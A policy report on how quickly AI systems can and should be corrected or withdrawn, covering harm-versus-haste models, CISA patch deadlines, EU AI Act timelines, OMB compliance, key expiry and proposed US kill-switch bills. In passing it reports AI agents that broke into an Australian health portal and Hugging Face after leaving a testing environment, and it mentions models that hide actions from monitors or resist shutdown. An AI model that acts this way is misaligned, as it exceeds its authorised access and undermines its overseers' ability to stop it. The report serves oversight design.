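The first three rows are targets or design limits, and the others record what happened. The September incident shows how far what happens can differ from a target or limit, since the pause rule was in force that day.

Comparisons between corrections depend on the starting point. The June shutdown looks far quicker than Galactica's, but it is timed from the government's order, which leaves out the time officials took to learn of the problem and decide. Fable 5 had already been on sale for three days by then, so the two withdrawals took equally long when measured from release. The Pentagon's 220 days are also counted from an order, but that order deliberately allowed six months of them.

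### Why a median hides the slow cases

A company that reports its speed will probably give a median, the time within which it resolves half of its cases. Suppose it has 100 incidents in a year and stops 90 of them in an hour each and the other ten in 60 days each. The median is one hour. The fast cases add up to 90 hours of exposure and the slow ones to 14,400, so more than 99% of the exposure comes from cases whose length does not affect the median. Halving the time for the 90 fast cases would lower the median to 30 minutes and cut total exposure by 45 hours, while halving the time for the ten slow cases would cut exposure by 7,200 hours without changing the median.

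Medians for separate stages can also mislead because they may not add up to the median for the whole correction. Suppose each of the five stages takes ten minutes in 80% of cases and a full day in the other 20%. The stage medians then add up to 50 minutes. But if delays in different stages are independent, all five stages go quickly in only about 33% of corrections (0.8⁵), so about two in three corrections take more than a day. If the same difficult incidents are instead slow at every stage, 80% of corrections take 50 minutes and the other 20% take five days.

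Phrases such as "almost always" can also hide long delays. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that its reviews "almost always happen within a week" of the activity. If Anthropic did 50 reviews a week, or 2,600 a year, and 1% were late, there would be 26 late reviews a year, and readers couldn't tell from the statement whether those took eight days or eighty. A regulator would learn more from the longest review times and the number of reviews still open.

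Even a full list of times leaves out incidents that nobody has found. They have no end date, so averages exclude them until someone finds them. On 10 August 2026, the intrusion into the Australian portal was 53 days old and would have been missing from any figure OpenAI published that day.

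## Setting a deadline by the speed of the harm

The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude, and OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to clear a serious alert or pause the run. Whether either limit is too long or too short depends on how much harm the system does in the meantime and on what goes wrong when people hurry. The calculation differs for a system that does a little harm every day, one that carries a small daily risk of a single disaster, and one whose damage can't be undone after a certain date.

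### Steady harm

Suppose the benefits agency's fraud model from the first section wrongly stops two payments a day. The agency can replace it quickly by overworking its staff and skipping tests, but the replacement will then make mistakes too. Call the daily harm *h*, the length of the phase-out in days *D*, and the cost of haste *K*/*D*, which halves whenever the phase-out doubles. Then:

Total harm = *hD* + *K*/*D*

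With *h* = 2 and *K* = 1,800, a 180-day phase-out leads to 370 wrongly stopped payments, 360 while the old model runs and 10 from haste. A three-day phase-out leads to 6 + 600 = 606. Shortening a phase-out of *D* days by one day prevents *h* wrongly stopped payments but adds about *K*/*D*² from haste. The total is lowest where these two amounts are equal, at *D* = √(*K*/*h*), which here is √900 = 30 days and gives a total of 60 + 60 = 120.

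A rough estimate is usually good enough. A deadline of 15 or 60 days, half or double the best one, raises the total harm only from 120 to 150. Because of the square root, an official who gets *K* wrong by a factor of four misses the best deadline by only a factor of two. But a deadline of 180 days, six times the best one, triples the total harm.

The formula assumes that the old system does full harm until the last day. If use instead falls evenly to zero over the phase-out, the harm from delay halves and the best deadline becomes √(2*K*/*h*), or about 42 days. But Pentagon staff were "slow-rolling" their replacement of Claude, which is a reason to plan for full harm until the last day. The shape of *K*/*D* is also an assumption, but some steps, such as security approval, may take a minimum time regardless of effort.

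### A single severe event

A model that helps people find software flaws might do no harm for months and then contribute to an attack that shuts a hospital. If the chance of such an event is *p* each day, and one day's luck does not affect the next, the chance that it comes before the correction is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*D*

If a harm has a 1% chance of occurring each day, the chance that it occurs before a correction takes effect is about 3% for a correction that takes 3 days, 26% for 30 days and 84% for 180 days. An official willing to accept a 5% chance has five days to put the correction into effect.

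To weigh this risk against the harm from haste, the official has to measure both in the same units. If the attack would be as bad as 10,000 wrongly stopped payments, a 1% daily chance of it is an expected harm of 100 such payments a day. With *K* still at 1,800, the best deadline is √18, or about four days.

A record without a disaster is weak evidence that *p*, the daily chance of one, is low. If *p* were 3%, a system would still run for 100 days without a disaster about one time in twenty. At that rate, a 30-day phase-out would carry a 60% chance of disaster.

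### Harm that nobody can undo after a known date

Suppose a developer plans to publish a model's weights in 30 days, and the model has a dangerous ability that nobody has noticed yet. Nobody can recall published weights, so within those 30 days someone has to detect the problem, someone has to decide to hold the weights back, and the developer has to change its plans.

Detecting the harm, deciding what to do and making the change might typically take 8, 4 and 2 days, which leaves 16 days to spare before a 30-day deadline. But if the slowest tenth of cases at each stage take 20, 10 and 6 days, a case that is slow at every stage takes 36 days and misses the deadline. The margin should therefore be based on the slow cases. Adding up the slow times is too cautious if delays at different stages are unrelated, but about right if the same difficult cases are slow at each stage.

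Working backwards from the deadline gives each person a date. If the change can take 6 days, the decision is due by day 24, and if the decision can take 10 days, detection is due by day 14. OpenAI took 54 days to discover its agent's intrusion into the Australian health portal. If detection might take that long, faster decisions will not help, and the developer has to postpone publication.

For the largest risks, nobody knows when it will be too late to act. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, ask whether institutions can recognise dangerous processes and act "while effective intervention remains possible". Their framework compares the growth of AI's capabilities with the growth of society's means of control, but they accept that neither has an agreed measure and offer no timings. A regulator can therefore only guess the chance of passing the point of no return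 on any given day, and treat passing it as a single severe event.

### Where the numbers would come from

The daily harm is the easiest number to estimate, because an agency can recheck a sample of the system's decisions. Suppose the fraud model makes 100 decisions a day and reviewers find 4 errors in a sample of 200. The estimate is 2 errors a day, but with so small a sample the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 5. The best deadline then ranges widely, from 60 days at the lowest error rate to 19 days at the highest, but even 60 days is far below 180.

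The damage from rushing is harder to estimate. The people who will have to do the work know most about it, but they have a reason to exaggerate. An official could ask them to estimate it at two different speeds, then compare the answers with earlier switches, such as the Treasury's move away from Claude. Campaigners for a ban have the opposite incentive, so they may overstate the daily harm.

The chance of a severe event is usually the least certain estimate, since disasters are rare and a new model has a short history. An official can test a proposed deadline against a low and a high estimate of that chance. A 30-day phase-out carries a 3% risk if the daily chance is 0.1%, and a 26% risk if it is 1%. If 30 days is acceptable only at the low estimate, the official needs either better evidence or a way to reduce the risk during the phase-out.

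### Stopping first and correcting later

An interim stop halts the system at once, and the lasting correction follows when it is ready. Once the system is off, the daily harm changes from *h* to *s*, the harm of doing without it.

If the benefits agency can stop the system and check applications by hand, and doing so causes harm equal to half a wrongly stopped payment a day, the best deadline for the replacement doubles to √(1,800 ÷ 0.5) = 60 days. This allows more time for careful work, and the total harm still falls from 120 to 60. If doing without a system would cause harm of 8 a day, as it might where a hospital has no one else to read its scans, it is better to leave the system running and fix it quickly. A good fallback, which the next section covers, lowers *s*.

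Officials can also order a stop before they are sure. In the benefits example, stopping is the better choice whenever the chance that the problem is real is above *s*/*h*, or 0.5 ÷ 2 = 25%. Officials can lift the stop if the alarm proves false, but they can't undo a disaster or the release of a model's weights. The correction of Fable 5 in June followed this sequence, and the model returned 19 days after the shutdown.

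An interim stop needs a review date, or it may turn into a withdrawal that nobody decided on.

### The most dangerous uses first

An order often covers many uses that do harm at very different speeds. If three uses have the same *K* of 1,800, the formula for steady harm gives them very different deadlines:

| Daily harm | Best deadline | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 300 days | 12 |
| 2 | 30 days | 120 |
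| 200 | 3 days | 1,200 |

The staged deadlines lead to a total harm of 1,332, compared with 2,089 under the best single deadline for all three uses, which is about five days. That deadline is too long for the most harmful use and needlessly short for the least harmful.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now staggers its deadlines for civilian federal agencies to fix software flaws. Under *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding directive of 10 June, an agency considers whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether attackers are known to have exploited the flaw, whether they could automate every step of an attack, and whether they would gain partial or total control. CISA publishes the last three answers for every catalogued flaw, so the agency only has to determine whether its system is exposed.

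If a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency has three days to fix it and must check whether attackers have already got in, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. VPNCentral's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities* gives the other deadlines as 14 and 60 days, with the least urgent flaws left until the next scheduled upgrade. CISA tried the scheme on one large agency's flaws and found that 1% fell under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait for an upgrade.

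The order of work can matter more than its speed. Suppose a team has 1,000 flaws to fix and can fix ten a day. Ten of the flaws are urgent, and each of those has a 1% chance of being exploited each day until it is fixed. If the team works in random order, attackers will exploit about four of the ten before the team reaches them. If it fixes the urgent ones first, the expected number falls to about 0.1 for the same amount of work.

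Earlier rules made this harder. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2021), 10,342 of the 18,358 new flaws that industry partners identified in 2020 counted as critical or high severity. When more than half of all flaws are urgent, nobody can use the label to decide where to start. The 2021 directive narrowed the list to flaws that attackers were known to have used. It set a 14-day window, which is now three days, according to TechTarget's *What CISA's new remediation directive means for CISOs*. CISA shortened the limit partly because of AI, which it told Nextgov can help attackers "find and exploit vulnerabilities", so *p* has gone up.

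How well agencies met the old limits is unclear. They had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that nobody penalised them for missing a deadline. The closest figures come from Verizon's 2026 data breach report, which CISA officials cite. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose to 43 days. That median presumably excludes flaws they never finished fixing. The figures cover organisations in general, including many that CISA cannot give orders to, so federal agencies may have done better or worse.

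There is no record yet for the new limits, which agencies must meet by 7 December 2026, 180 days after the directive. Six days after the directive, FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services, announced the same deadline for suppliers to adopt matching rules (FedRAMP, 2026). Suppliers therefore had 174 days to prepare, compared with the 54 days that the Air Force laboratory's July letter had given its contractors.

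An official could sort AI systems by similar questions: whether the system affects the public, whether it has already caused harm, whether it acts without a person's approval, and whether anyone can reverse the result.

### The European Union's moving dates

The EU's AI Act has separate deadlines for correcting a system, reporting an incident and obeying a regulator's order. A company that supplies a high-risk system, such as one for screening job applicants, must correct it "immediately" once it has reason to think the system breaches the Act. The European Commission's *Article 20* page (text as at 27 July 2026) lists the options as repairing, withdrawing, disabling or recalling the system. "Immediately" suits harms of every speed but is hard to enforce because a supplier that took three weeks can argue it could not have acted faster.

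According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a supplier has 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 if the infringement is widespread or the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The regulator must then take appropriate measures within 7 days, so the two steps can take up to 22, 17 or 9 days in total. The short limit for infrastructure makes sense if failures there spread quickly. But a faulty medical system that has killed one patient may kill another within ten days, so preventing further deaths depends mostly on the supplier's separate duty to correct the system immediately.

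All these periods start when the supplier or the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident, so they don't include the time taken to detect it. Suppliers can meet a short limit by sending an incomplete report first and a full one later. They must tell the authorities before making any change during their investigation that could hide the cause. This is another reason to switch a system off before repairing it, since switching it off preserves the evidence.

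National regulators can also order a correction. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* sets a maximum of 15 working days for the company to comply, and the regulator doesn't have to impose provisional measures, such as a ban on sales, until the company has missed its deadline. Three weeks is reasonable for steady, moderate harm, but a severe event with a 1% chance of happening each day has a 19% chance of happening in that time. The regulator can set a shorter deadline and should do so in such cases.

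In July 2026 the EU postponed many of these duties. The rules for high-risk systems, including the duty of immediate correction, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the amending law on EUR-Lex, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Council of the EU (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national regulators. Companies could not sensibly meet the deadline before both were ready. The Commission was also due to issue guidance on incident reports by 2 August 2025, but published a draft 55 days late, on 26 September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

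The chapter on incident reports and regulators' orders kept its original date and has applied since August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027, so the duty to report incidents probably covers no systems yet. Regulators' power to order corrections is wider, and they can already use it against systems that break the act's bans.

Many older systems will remain exempt from the high-risk rules for longer. If a system is on the market before the new date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. A company with an old hiring tool may therefore have a reason not to improve it.

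The amendment also moved supervision of some systems to the Commission's AI Office, including those built into the largest online platforms and most of those whose maker also developed the underlying model. If a national regulator suspects a problem with one of these systems, it can ask the AI Office to step in, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. If a severe event had a 1% chance of happening each day, the chance of one within those four months would be about 70%. The AI Office can act sooner, or without a request. It can also fine a company that disobeys an order up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, which gives a large company a stronger incentive to comply than the Dutch court's capped penalty in the Grok case.

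The Commission's draft guidance also sets a 24-hour deadline. According to the law firm Freshfields, if an organisation using a system reports an incident to the supplier and gets no answer in that time, the supplier's duties pass to that organisation. The rule keeps an unresponsive supplier from delaying action on the incident, although an organisation that only uses a system may be unable to repair it.

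### One year for every federal agency

A 2025 memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), set a single deadline. Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to put basic safeguards in place for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing, an assessment of the system's effects, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that didn't meet the requirements.

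OMB also told agencies to plan for switching off a poorly performing system until it complied, and to give up the system if they could not reduce the risk. But every use had the same year to comply, whether the system helped doctors read breast scans or removed personal details from documents. The safeguards do not apply to national security systems or intelligence agencies, and small, temporary pilots are exempt under certain conditions.

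After the date passed, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. Their findings, in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, are the best public record of an order to stop non-compliant AI:

- The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance details for 90 high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to development.
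- NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its own published list showed that the monitoring rules were unfinished and nobody had completed the independent review.
- The State Department said it had decommissioned nothing, but its list showed one high-impact use as retired. The entries for its other two did not mention an established appeal process.
- The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified one system as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did the same with two, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at a national laboratory.
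- Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, neither answered nor published an updated list.

The deadline led some agencies to stop or reconsider systems, but the evidence that it worked is weakest where the stakes are high. Homeland Security officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by matching their faces against a database. The public could not tell whether the app met the rules. The department had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this was no excuse because the date had been known for a year.

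The list entries also record only what agencies report. If an agency fills in nine boxes for each of 90 systems, someone still has to check that the safeguards work.

### False reports, waivers and rushed replacements

Critics of short deadlines argue that people who cannot meet them will claim that they have, ask for exemptions, or install something worse in a hurry. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, is "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day limit. He also expects the limit to apply often, and he may be right, because CISA's finding that it would apply to 1% of flaws comes from a single agency. Even at 1%, an agency that handles 10,000 flaws a year would face about two such deadlines a week.

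The 2026 record supports the worry about false reports, but it doesn't show that short deadlines cause them. NASA's statement didn't match its list, even though the agency had a year's notice. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that agencies had been working on similar safeguards since March 2024, so in practice they had two years. A more likely cause is that nobody promptly checked whether the agencies' reports were true.

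A short deadline can also be worth having when some of the reports are false. Take the fraud model again, with *h* = 2 and *K* = 1,800, and suppose many offices run it. Under a 30-day deadline, one office in five falsely reports success and keeps the model until an audit on day 180. The honest offices each suffer a harm of 120 and the others 360, for an average of 168. Under a 90-day deadline, only one in twenty lies, but the honest offices suffer 200 each and the average is 208. The shorter deadline remains better until about 37% of offices lie. If the audit comes on day 60, the average under the 30-day deadline falls to 120, so a prompt check is worth more than a longer deadline. (The section on checking corrections explains how to do one.)

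Under OMB's rules, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard only after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical work. The officer must renew the waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Few waivers were in use in April. One of them, at the Energy Department, covered a document search tool that did not need a waiver because the department had not classed it as high-impact.

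Reclassifying a system removes every safeguard at once, so an agency short of time may prefer it to a waiver. In these cases reclassification may also have been correct, since an office assistant like Copilot is seldom the main basis for a decision about someone's rights, and the same is probably true of a records system. Still, a reclassification made in the month of the deadline deserves a review by someone outside the agency.

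A waiver is much better than a false report, because the regulator learns which systems are still running and why. But a year-long waiver for a system that wrongly stops two payments a day would mean another 730 wrongly stopped payments. Waivers of 30 days, renewable only with fresh evidence, would still allow for real difficulties and would add only 60 wrongly stopped payments each.

Rushed replacement is the most serious of the three problems, because it can do harm even when everyone is honest. CISA acknowledged in 2021 that organisations struggle to find time to test fixes before installing them, and Lauren Kahn warned that military staff might trust an unfamiliar model too readily. The formula already includes the damage from haste as *K*, and where *K* is large the best deadline is longer. If the harm is too fast for a longer deadline, an interim stop gives people time to test the replacement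 while the old system is off. Without a usable fallback, officials have to choose between a dangerous system and a hasty replacement, whatever deadline they set.

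## Preparing a system so that it can be withdrawn

An agency that waits for a withdrawal order before building a fallback will then need weeks to test it. It also has to find out where the model runs, decide who may switch it off and get the supplier to remove its access. All of this is easier before the order, while the supplier still wants the contract.

### A list of every place the model runs

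An order to withdraw a system stops only the uses that somebody knows about. When the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended Claude, it left out a security product that used the model through Amazon. The department could have seen the connection in a list sorted by underlying model, but not in a list of product names.

A useful record of an AI system lists the model and version, the company whose servers run it, the account that pays for it, the access keys, and the person who can switch it off. When the system is bought, usually only the supplier knows most of these details, so the purchase contract has to require the supplier to disclose which models it uses and report any change.

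Few organisations keep such a list. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) cites a review by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that only 5 of the 20 federal agencies it examined had comprehensive data on each of their AI uses. The paper also cites a survey in which half of organisations could not produce a complete record of access to their AI systems within one business day. An organisation that slow would use up a third of a three-day deadline before it knew whom to cut off.

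The main burden is keeping the list up to date. If 3% of entries go out of date each month and nobody corrects them, almost a third are wrong after a year (1 − 0.97¹² = 31%). Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi propose software that would scan an organisation's network for signs of AI use and add what it found to the list. They have not tested the design, and it would probably miss requests that a contractor's own servers send to a model.

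### A person who may stop the system and can

In many organisations, the official with the authority to stop a system has to find an engineer to do it, and engineers who could stop it immediately are afraid to act without permission. Giving one named person both the authority and the administrator rights removes that delay. It would also have helped OpenAI in September, when staff were unsure whether anyone should stop the run.

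Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite a 2026 report by the audit firm Schellman, which found that 42% of organisations place authority over AI with a single role, typically the chief information officer. That person often has no power to halt a system. Pistillo and colleagues write that at the leading AI companies, senior people such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees make the consequential decisions to proceed or stop. This suits a product launch that takes weeks to plan, but a committee is hard to assemble when a system must be halted at three in the morning.

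Deputies solve most of that problem. If each of three people can be reached within minutes 80% of the time, and their absences are unrelated, at least one is available 99.2% of the time (1 − 0.2³).

The organisation has to pay people to be on call, and some stops will be mistakes. A disgruntled employee could also misuse the power to stop the system. If one person can stop the system but two are needed to restart it, stopping stays fast and a hasty restart is less likely. Staff also need to know that they won't be punished for a stop made in good faith, or they will wait for someone senior anyway.

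### A fallback that staff have tried

People who have no fallback keep using a dangerous system because they can't do their work without it. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to agree on fallbacks with their customers in advance. In one of their scenarios, a company discovers that people are misusing its model and cuts the number of prompts allowed per hour. It exempts customers it has already identified as critical, such as emergency services, and discusses other systems with any critical customers it missed. Such an exemption has little downside, but it doesn't help if the company has to withdraw the whole model.

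An earlier version of the same model is usually the quickest replacement, because most prompts and workflows still work with it, but it may have the same fault. Another company's model is less likely to share the fault, though it needs more testing. Manual work doesn't depend on any model, but it is slow.

Suppose the benefits agency's fraud model handles 100 applications a day and staff can check 60 by hand. Without the model, the backlog grows by 40 a day and reaches 2,400 in the 60 days that the previous section allowed for a careful replacement. If staff keep checking 60 a day once the new model takes over new applications, they need another 40 days to clear it. The daily harm of doing without the system rises as applicants wait longer, whereas the previous section treated it as constant. The best deadline is therefore shorter than 60 days unless the agency can bring in more staff.

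The agency can measure its manual capacity by switching the model off for a day. The drill also reveals unlisted dependencies, such as a payment program that fails when it receives no fraud score. Work is slower that day, and the agency has to keep paying enough people who know how to do the job by hand.

### Payment that depends on removal

Evanston ended its contract with Flock and then had to cover the company's cameras. A customer has more leverage if the contract lets it withhold the last payment until the supplier has closed its accounts, cancelled its keys, cut its data links and collected its equipment. The contract should list each of these steps separately, because a supplier could stop its own service but leave a data link to another agency running. It can also let the customer remove leftover equipment at the supplier's expense, and require the supplier to keep fixing faults and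 preserving logs until access ends.

The customer has to hold back more money than the supplier would save by not removing the system. If the customer retains 5% of a £1 million contract and removal costs £80,000, the supplier is £30,000 better off forfeiting the £50,000. If the customer retains 10%, the supplier is £20,000 better off removing the system.

Suppliers will raise their prices to cover the risk, and small firms may be unable to wait for the money. The two sides may also argue over whether the removal is complete. The clause has little effect when only the customer has access to the system. Withholding money from Anthropic would not have removed Claude from the Pentagon's systems, because Anthropic could not reach them. A customer in that position needs to budget for removing the system itself.

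### Keys that expire

Revocation ends access by a deliberate act. If a provider cancels a key, every copy of that key stops working. But an organisation may have issued dozens of keys to different projects, and any it forgets to cancel will still work. Staff also sometimes delete a key from their own software without cancelling it at the provider, which leaves every other copy usable.

Forgotten keys are common. In 2025 the security company GitGuardian reported that 70% of the working keys and passwords it had found in public code in 2022 were still valid. The figure covers only leaked credentials, and it includes all kinds of software, not just AI. In March 2026, according to Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a tool that passes requests to AI models, and collected credentials from thousands of organisations before anyone noticed.

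An access key with an expiry date stops working automatically unless someone renews it. Once renewals stop, a key that lasts *N* days allows at most *N* more days of access, or *N*/2 on average if the order to withdraw the system comes at a random moment in the key's life.

Web certificates are the best precedent. A certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the genuine site. Issuers can revoke one early, but browsers don't check for revocations reliably, so a stolen certificate may remain useful until it expires. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers set common rules, voted to shorten the maximum lifetime in stages:

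| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime | Average time left at a random moment |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days |

Revocation is sometimes better than expiry. Suppose an organisation revokes its keys on the day of the order but overlooks 2% of them, and each overlooked key works for another year. The average access left per key is 0.02 × 365 = 7.3 days. With 47-day expiry alone, the average is 23.5 days, so revocation is better on average until the organisation overlooks more than about 6% of its keys. But the longest a key can keep working is a year under revocation, compared with 47 days under expiry. Using both reduces the average to 0.02 × 23.5 = 0.47 days, or about 11 hours, and keeps the 47-day maximum.

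Even a key with a short official life can last for ever if it is forgotten and software keeps renewing it automatically. The renewal software should therefore check that each key belongs to a system on the approved list, and refuse to renew any key that doesn't.

If a renewal fails, expiry can stop a system that nobody wanted to stop. In December 2018 an expired certificate in Ericsson's software cut off mobile data on Britain's O2 network for most of a day, affecting up to 32 million people. Shorter lifetimes require more renewals, which creates more chances for one to fail. With 1,000 systems and one failure in every 1,000 renewals, renewing once a year causes one failure a year, and renewing every 30 days causes about 12.

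Renewing keys early gives staff time to repair a failure, but it also means access lasts longer after a withdrawal order. If an organisation replaces each 47-day key after 30 days, staff have 17 days to notice a failed renewal. When an order comes, the current key has between 17 and 47 days left. The average is 32 days, compared with 23.5 if keys are replaced only when they expire.

How long an access key should last depends on what happens when the system stops. A contractor's test account can have a key that lasts a day. A hospital that relies on a model to read scans needs longer-lasting keys, an alarm well before they expire, and someone on call who can renew them by hand. Because these keys last longer, ending access quickly should depend mainly on revoking them.

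### One supplier or several

Vincent reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called its reliance on one model a mistake mainly because of concerns about quality. Michael argued that the lead among AI companies changes every month or even every week, so a military with one supplier may be left with a model that has fallen behind. He said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either.

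Having several suppliers also makes withdrawal easier. If each of two suppliers has a 10% chance of becoming unusable in a given year, and the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both that year is 1%. The State Department had built its chatbot on several models, so it could plan to drop Claude without shutting down the chatbot.

Each added supplier is another system to control, with its own contracts, keys, updates and security approvals. This matters most when an order forbids a use rather than a company. If an agency has an independent 95% chance of blocking the forbidden use at each of four suppliers, its chance of blocking it at all four is 81%. A second supplier gives users a way around a block at the first. Staff must also learn each model's typical mistakes.

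Sending every request through one gateway would let an agency block a use at all its suppliers at once. But the gateway would also be a single point of failure and an attractive target, as the attack on LiteLLM showed. For work that can't stop, having two well-tested suppliers probably justifies the extra control required, but the case for adding a fifth is weak.

The alternatives also have to be good enough to use. One official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription as in four hours on government systems, where they could not build agents. People with that experience have a strong reason to work outside government systems.

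### Emergency powers before Congress

Two bills introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July would let the government order an AI company to stop a model. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, jointly introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

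| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Companies subject to orders | Those offering a model that cost over $100 million in computing to develop and earned them at least $500 million in the previous year | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Grounds for an order | A serious incident has occurred | A catastrophic risk is present or impending |
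| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Duration | No end date | 45 days for a provisional order, then 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
| Maximum penalty for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical means to stop a model's output, end all access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would have 90 days to write the rules, and would have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The bill covers companies that operate a model as well as those that develop one, so it could apply to a large cloud host. It does not itself require companies to list every place a model runs or to practise a shutdown.

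The FRONTIER Act relies more on planning. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would have to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, including how they respond to incidents, and pay for an independent audit every year. The largest would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously. That organisation would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

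Orders under the FRONTIER Act could be much more precise than the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The secretary could restrict particular users, purposes or ways of access, or allow a model only with specified safeguards. Each order would have to include a timeline for compliance and the conditions for lifting it. An order would normally cover altered versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. Officials could no longer use other laws, including export controls, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

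An expired key ends access, but an expired order under the FRONTIER Act restores it, even if nobody has fixed the model. This protects companies from an interim stop that lasts for ever, but an overworked department could release a dangerous model by missing a date. The AI Kill Switch Act has the opposite weakness, because the department's delay could keep an unjustified stop in place. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would fail if the department did not answer within five days.

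Neither bill is law. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a September markup, where the committee would amend the bill and vote on it. In November Trahan outlined a revised version that would let stronger state laws stand. Obernolte has not formally joined it, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), which also describes two newer rival bills. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would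 give the Commerce Secretary power to issue emergency halting orders. That power would take effect almost at once, but most of the bill's other measures would wait 18 months. Democrats will control Congress from January with a Republican in the White House, and *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls the scope and timing of any new laws uncertain.

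Supporters of the bill quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu argue that no law now guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Critics doubt that the bill's powers would apply when needed. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, but Broadband Breakfast points out that it excludes incidents during structured testing, and the break-in began during such testing. It is unclear whether the exclusion would cover that incident. The bill defines red-teaming, one kind of excluded testing, as taking place "in a controlled environment", which the agents had left, but it also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it. Congress would do better to settle the point in the text.

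*Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the FRONTIER Act's strongest powers apply only to catastrophic risks. The bill sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The benefits agency's fraud model could wrongly stop two payments a day for years and remain far below that threshold. A high threshold is reasonable for powers this drastic, but it leaves most corrections to ordinary regulators and contracts. The AI Kill Switch Act sets lower thresholds of 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. It also covers a model that hides its actions from a monitor or resists a shutdown, even if no one has been hurt.

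TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the worry that a shutdown would interrupt the businesses that depend on a model. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the department writing the rules would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and companies would have to notify users of an order as far as practicable. But the notice could arrive after the model had stopped, and the bill does not require anyone to provide a replacement, so a hospital that used the model would still need its own fallback.

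## Checking that a correction took effect

Usage records or an independent test could settle whether the Pentagon had really stopped using Claude by October 2026, but nobody has published either.

### From a statement to a fall in harm

The table lists the five kinds of evidence that a correction worked, from weakest to strongest. The last column continues the example of the benefits agency, where a contractor was still running the withdrawn fraud model for one regional office.

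| Proof | What it can show | How the agency could have it and still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Someone takes responsibility for the claim | Headquarters doesn't know about the contractor |
| Changed setting | Someone gave the technical instruction in one place | The contractor's software has its own setting |
| Usage records | No requests came from the recorded accounts | The contractor pays through a different account |
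| Outside test | The model no longer responds on the routes tested | The testers skip the regional office |
| Fall in the harm | Fewer people have payments wrongly stopped | Fewer people applied that month |

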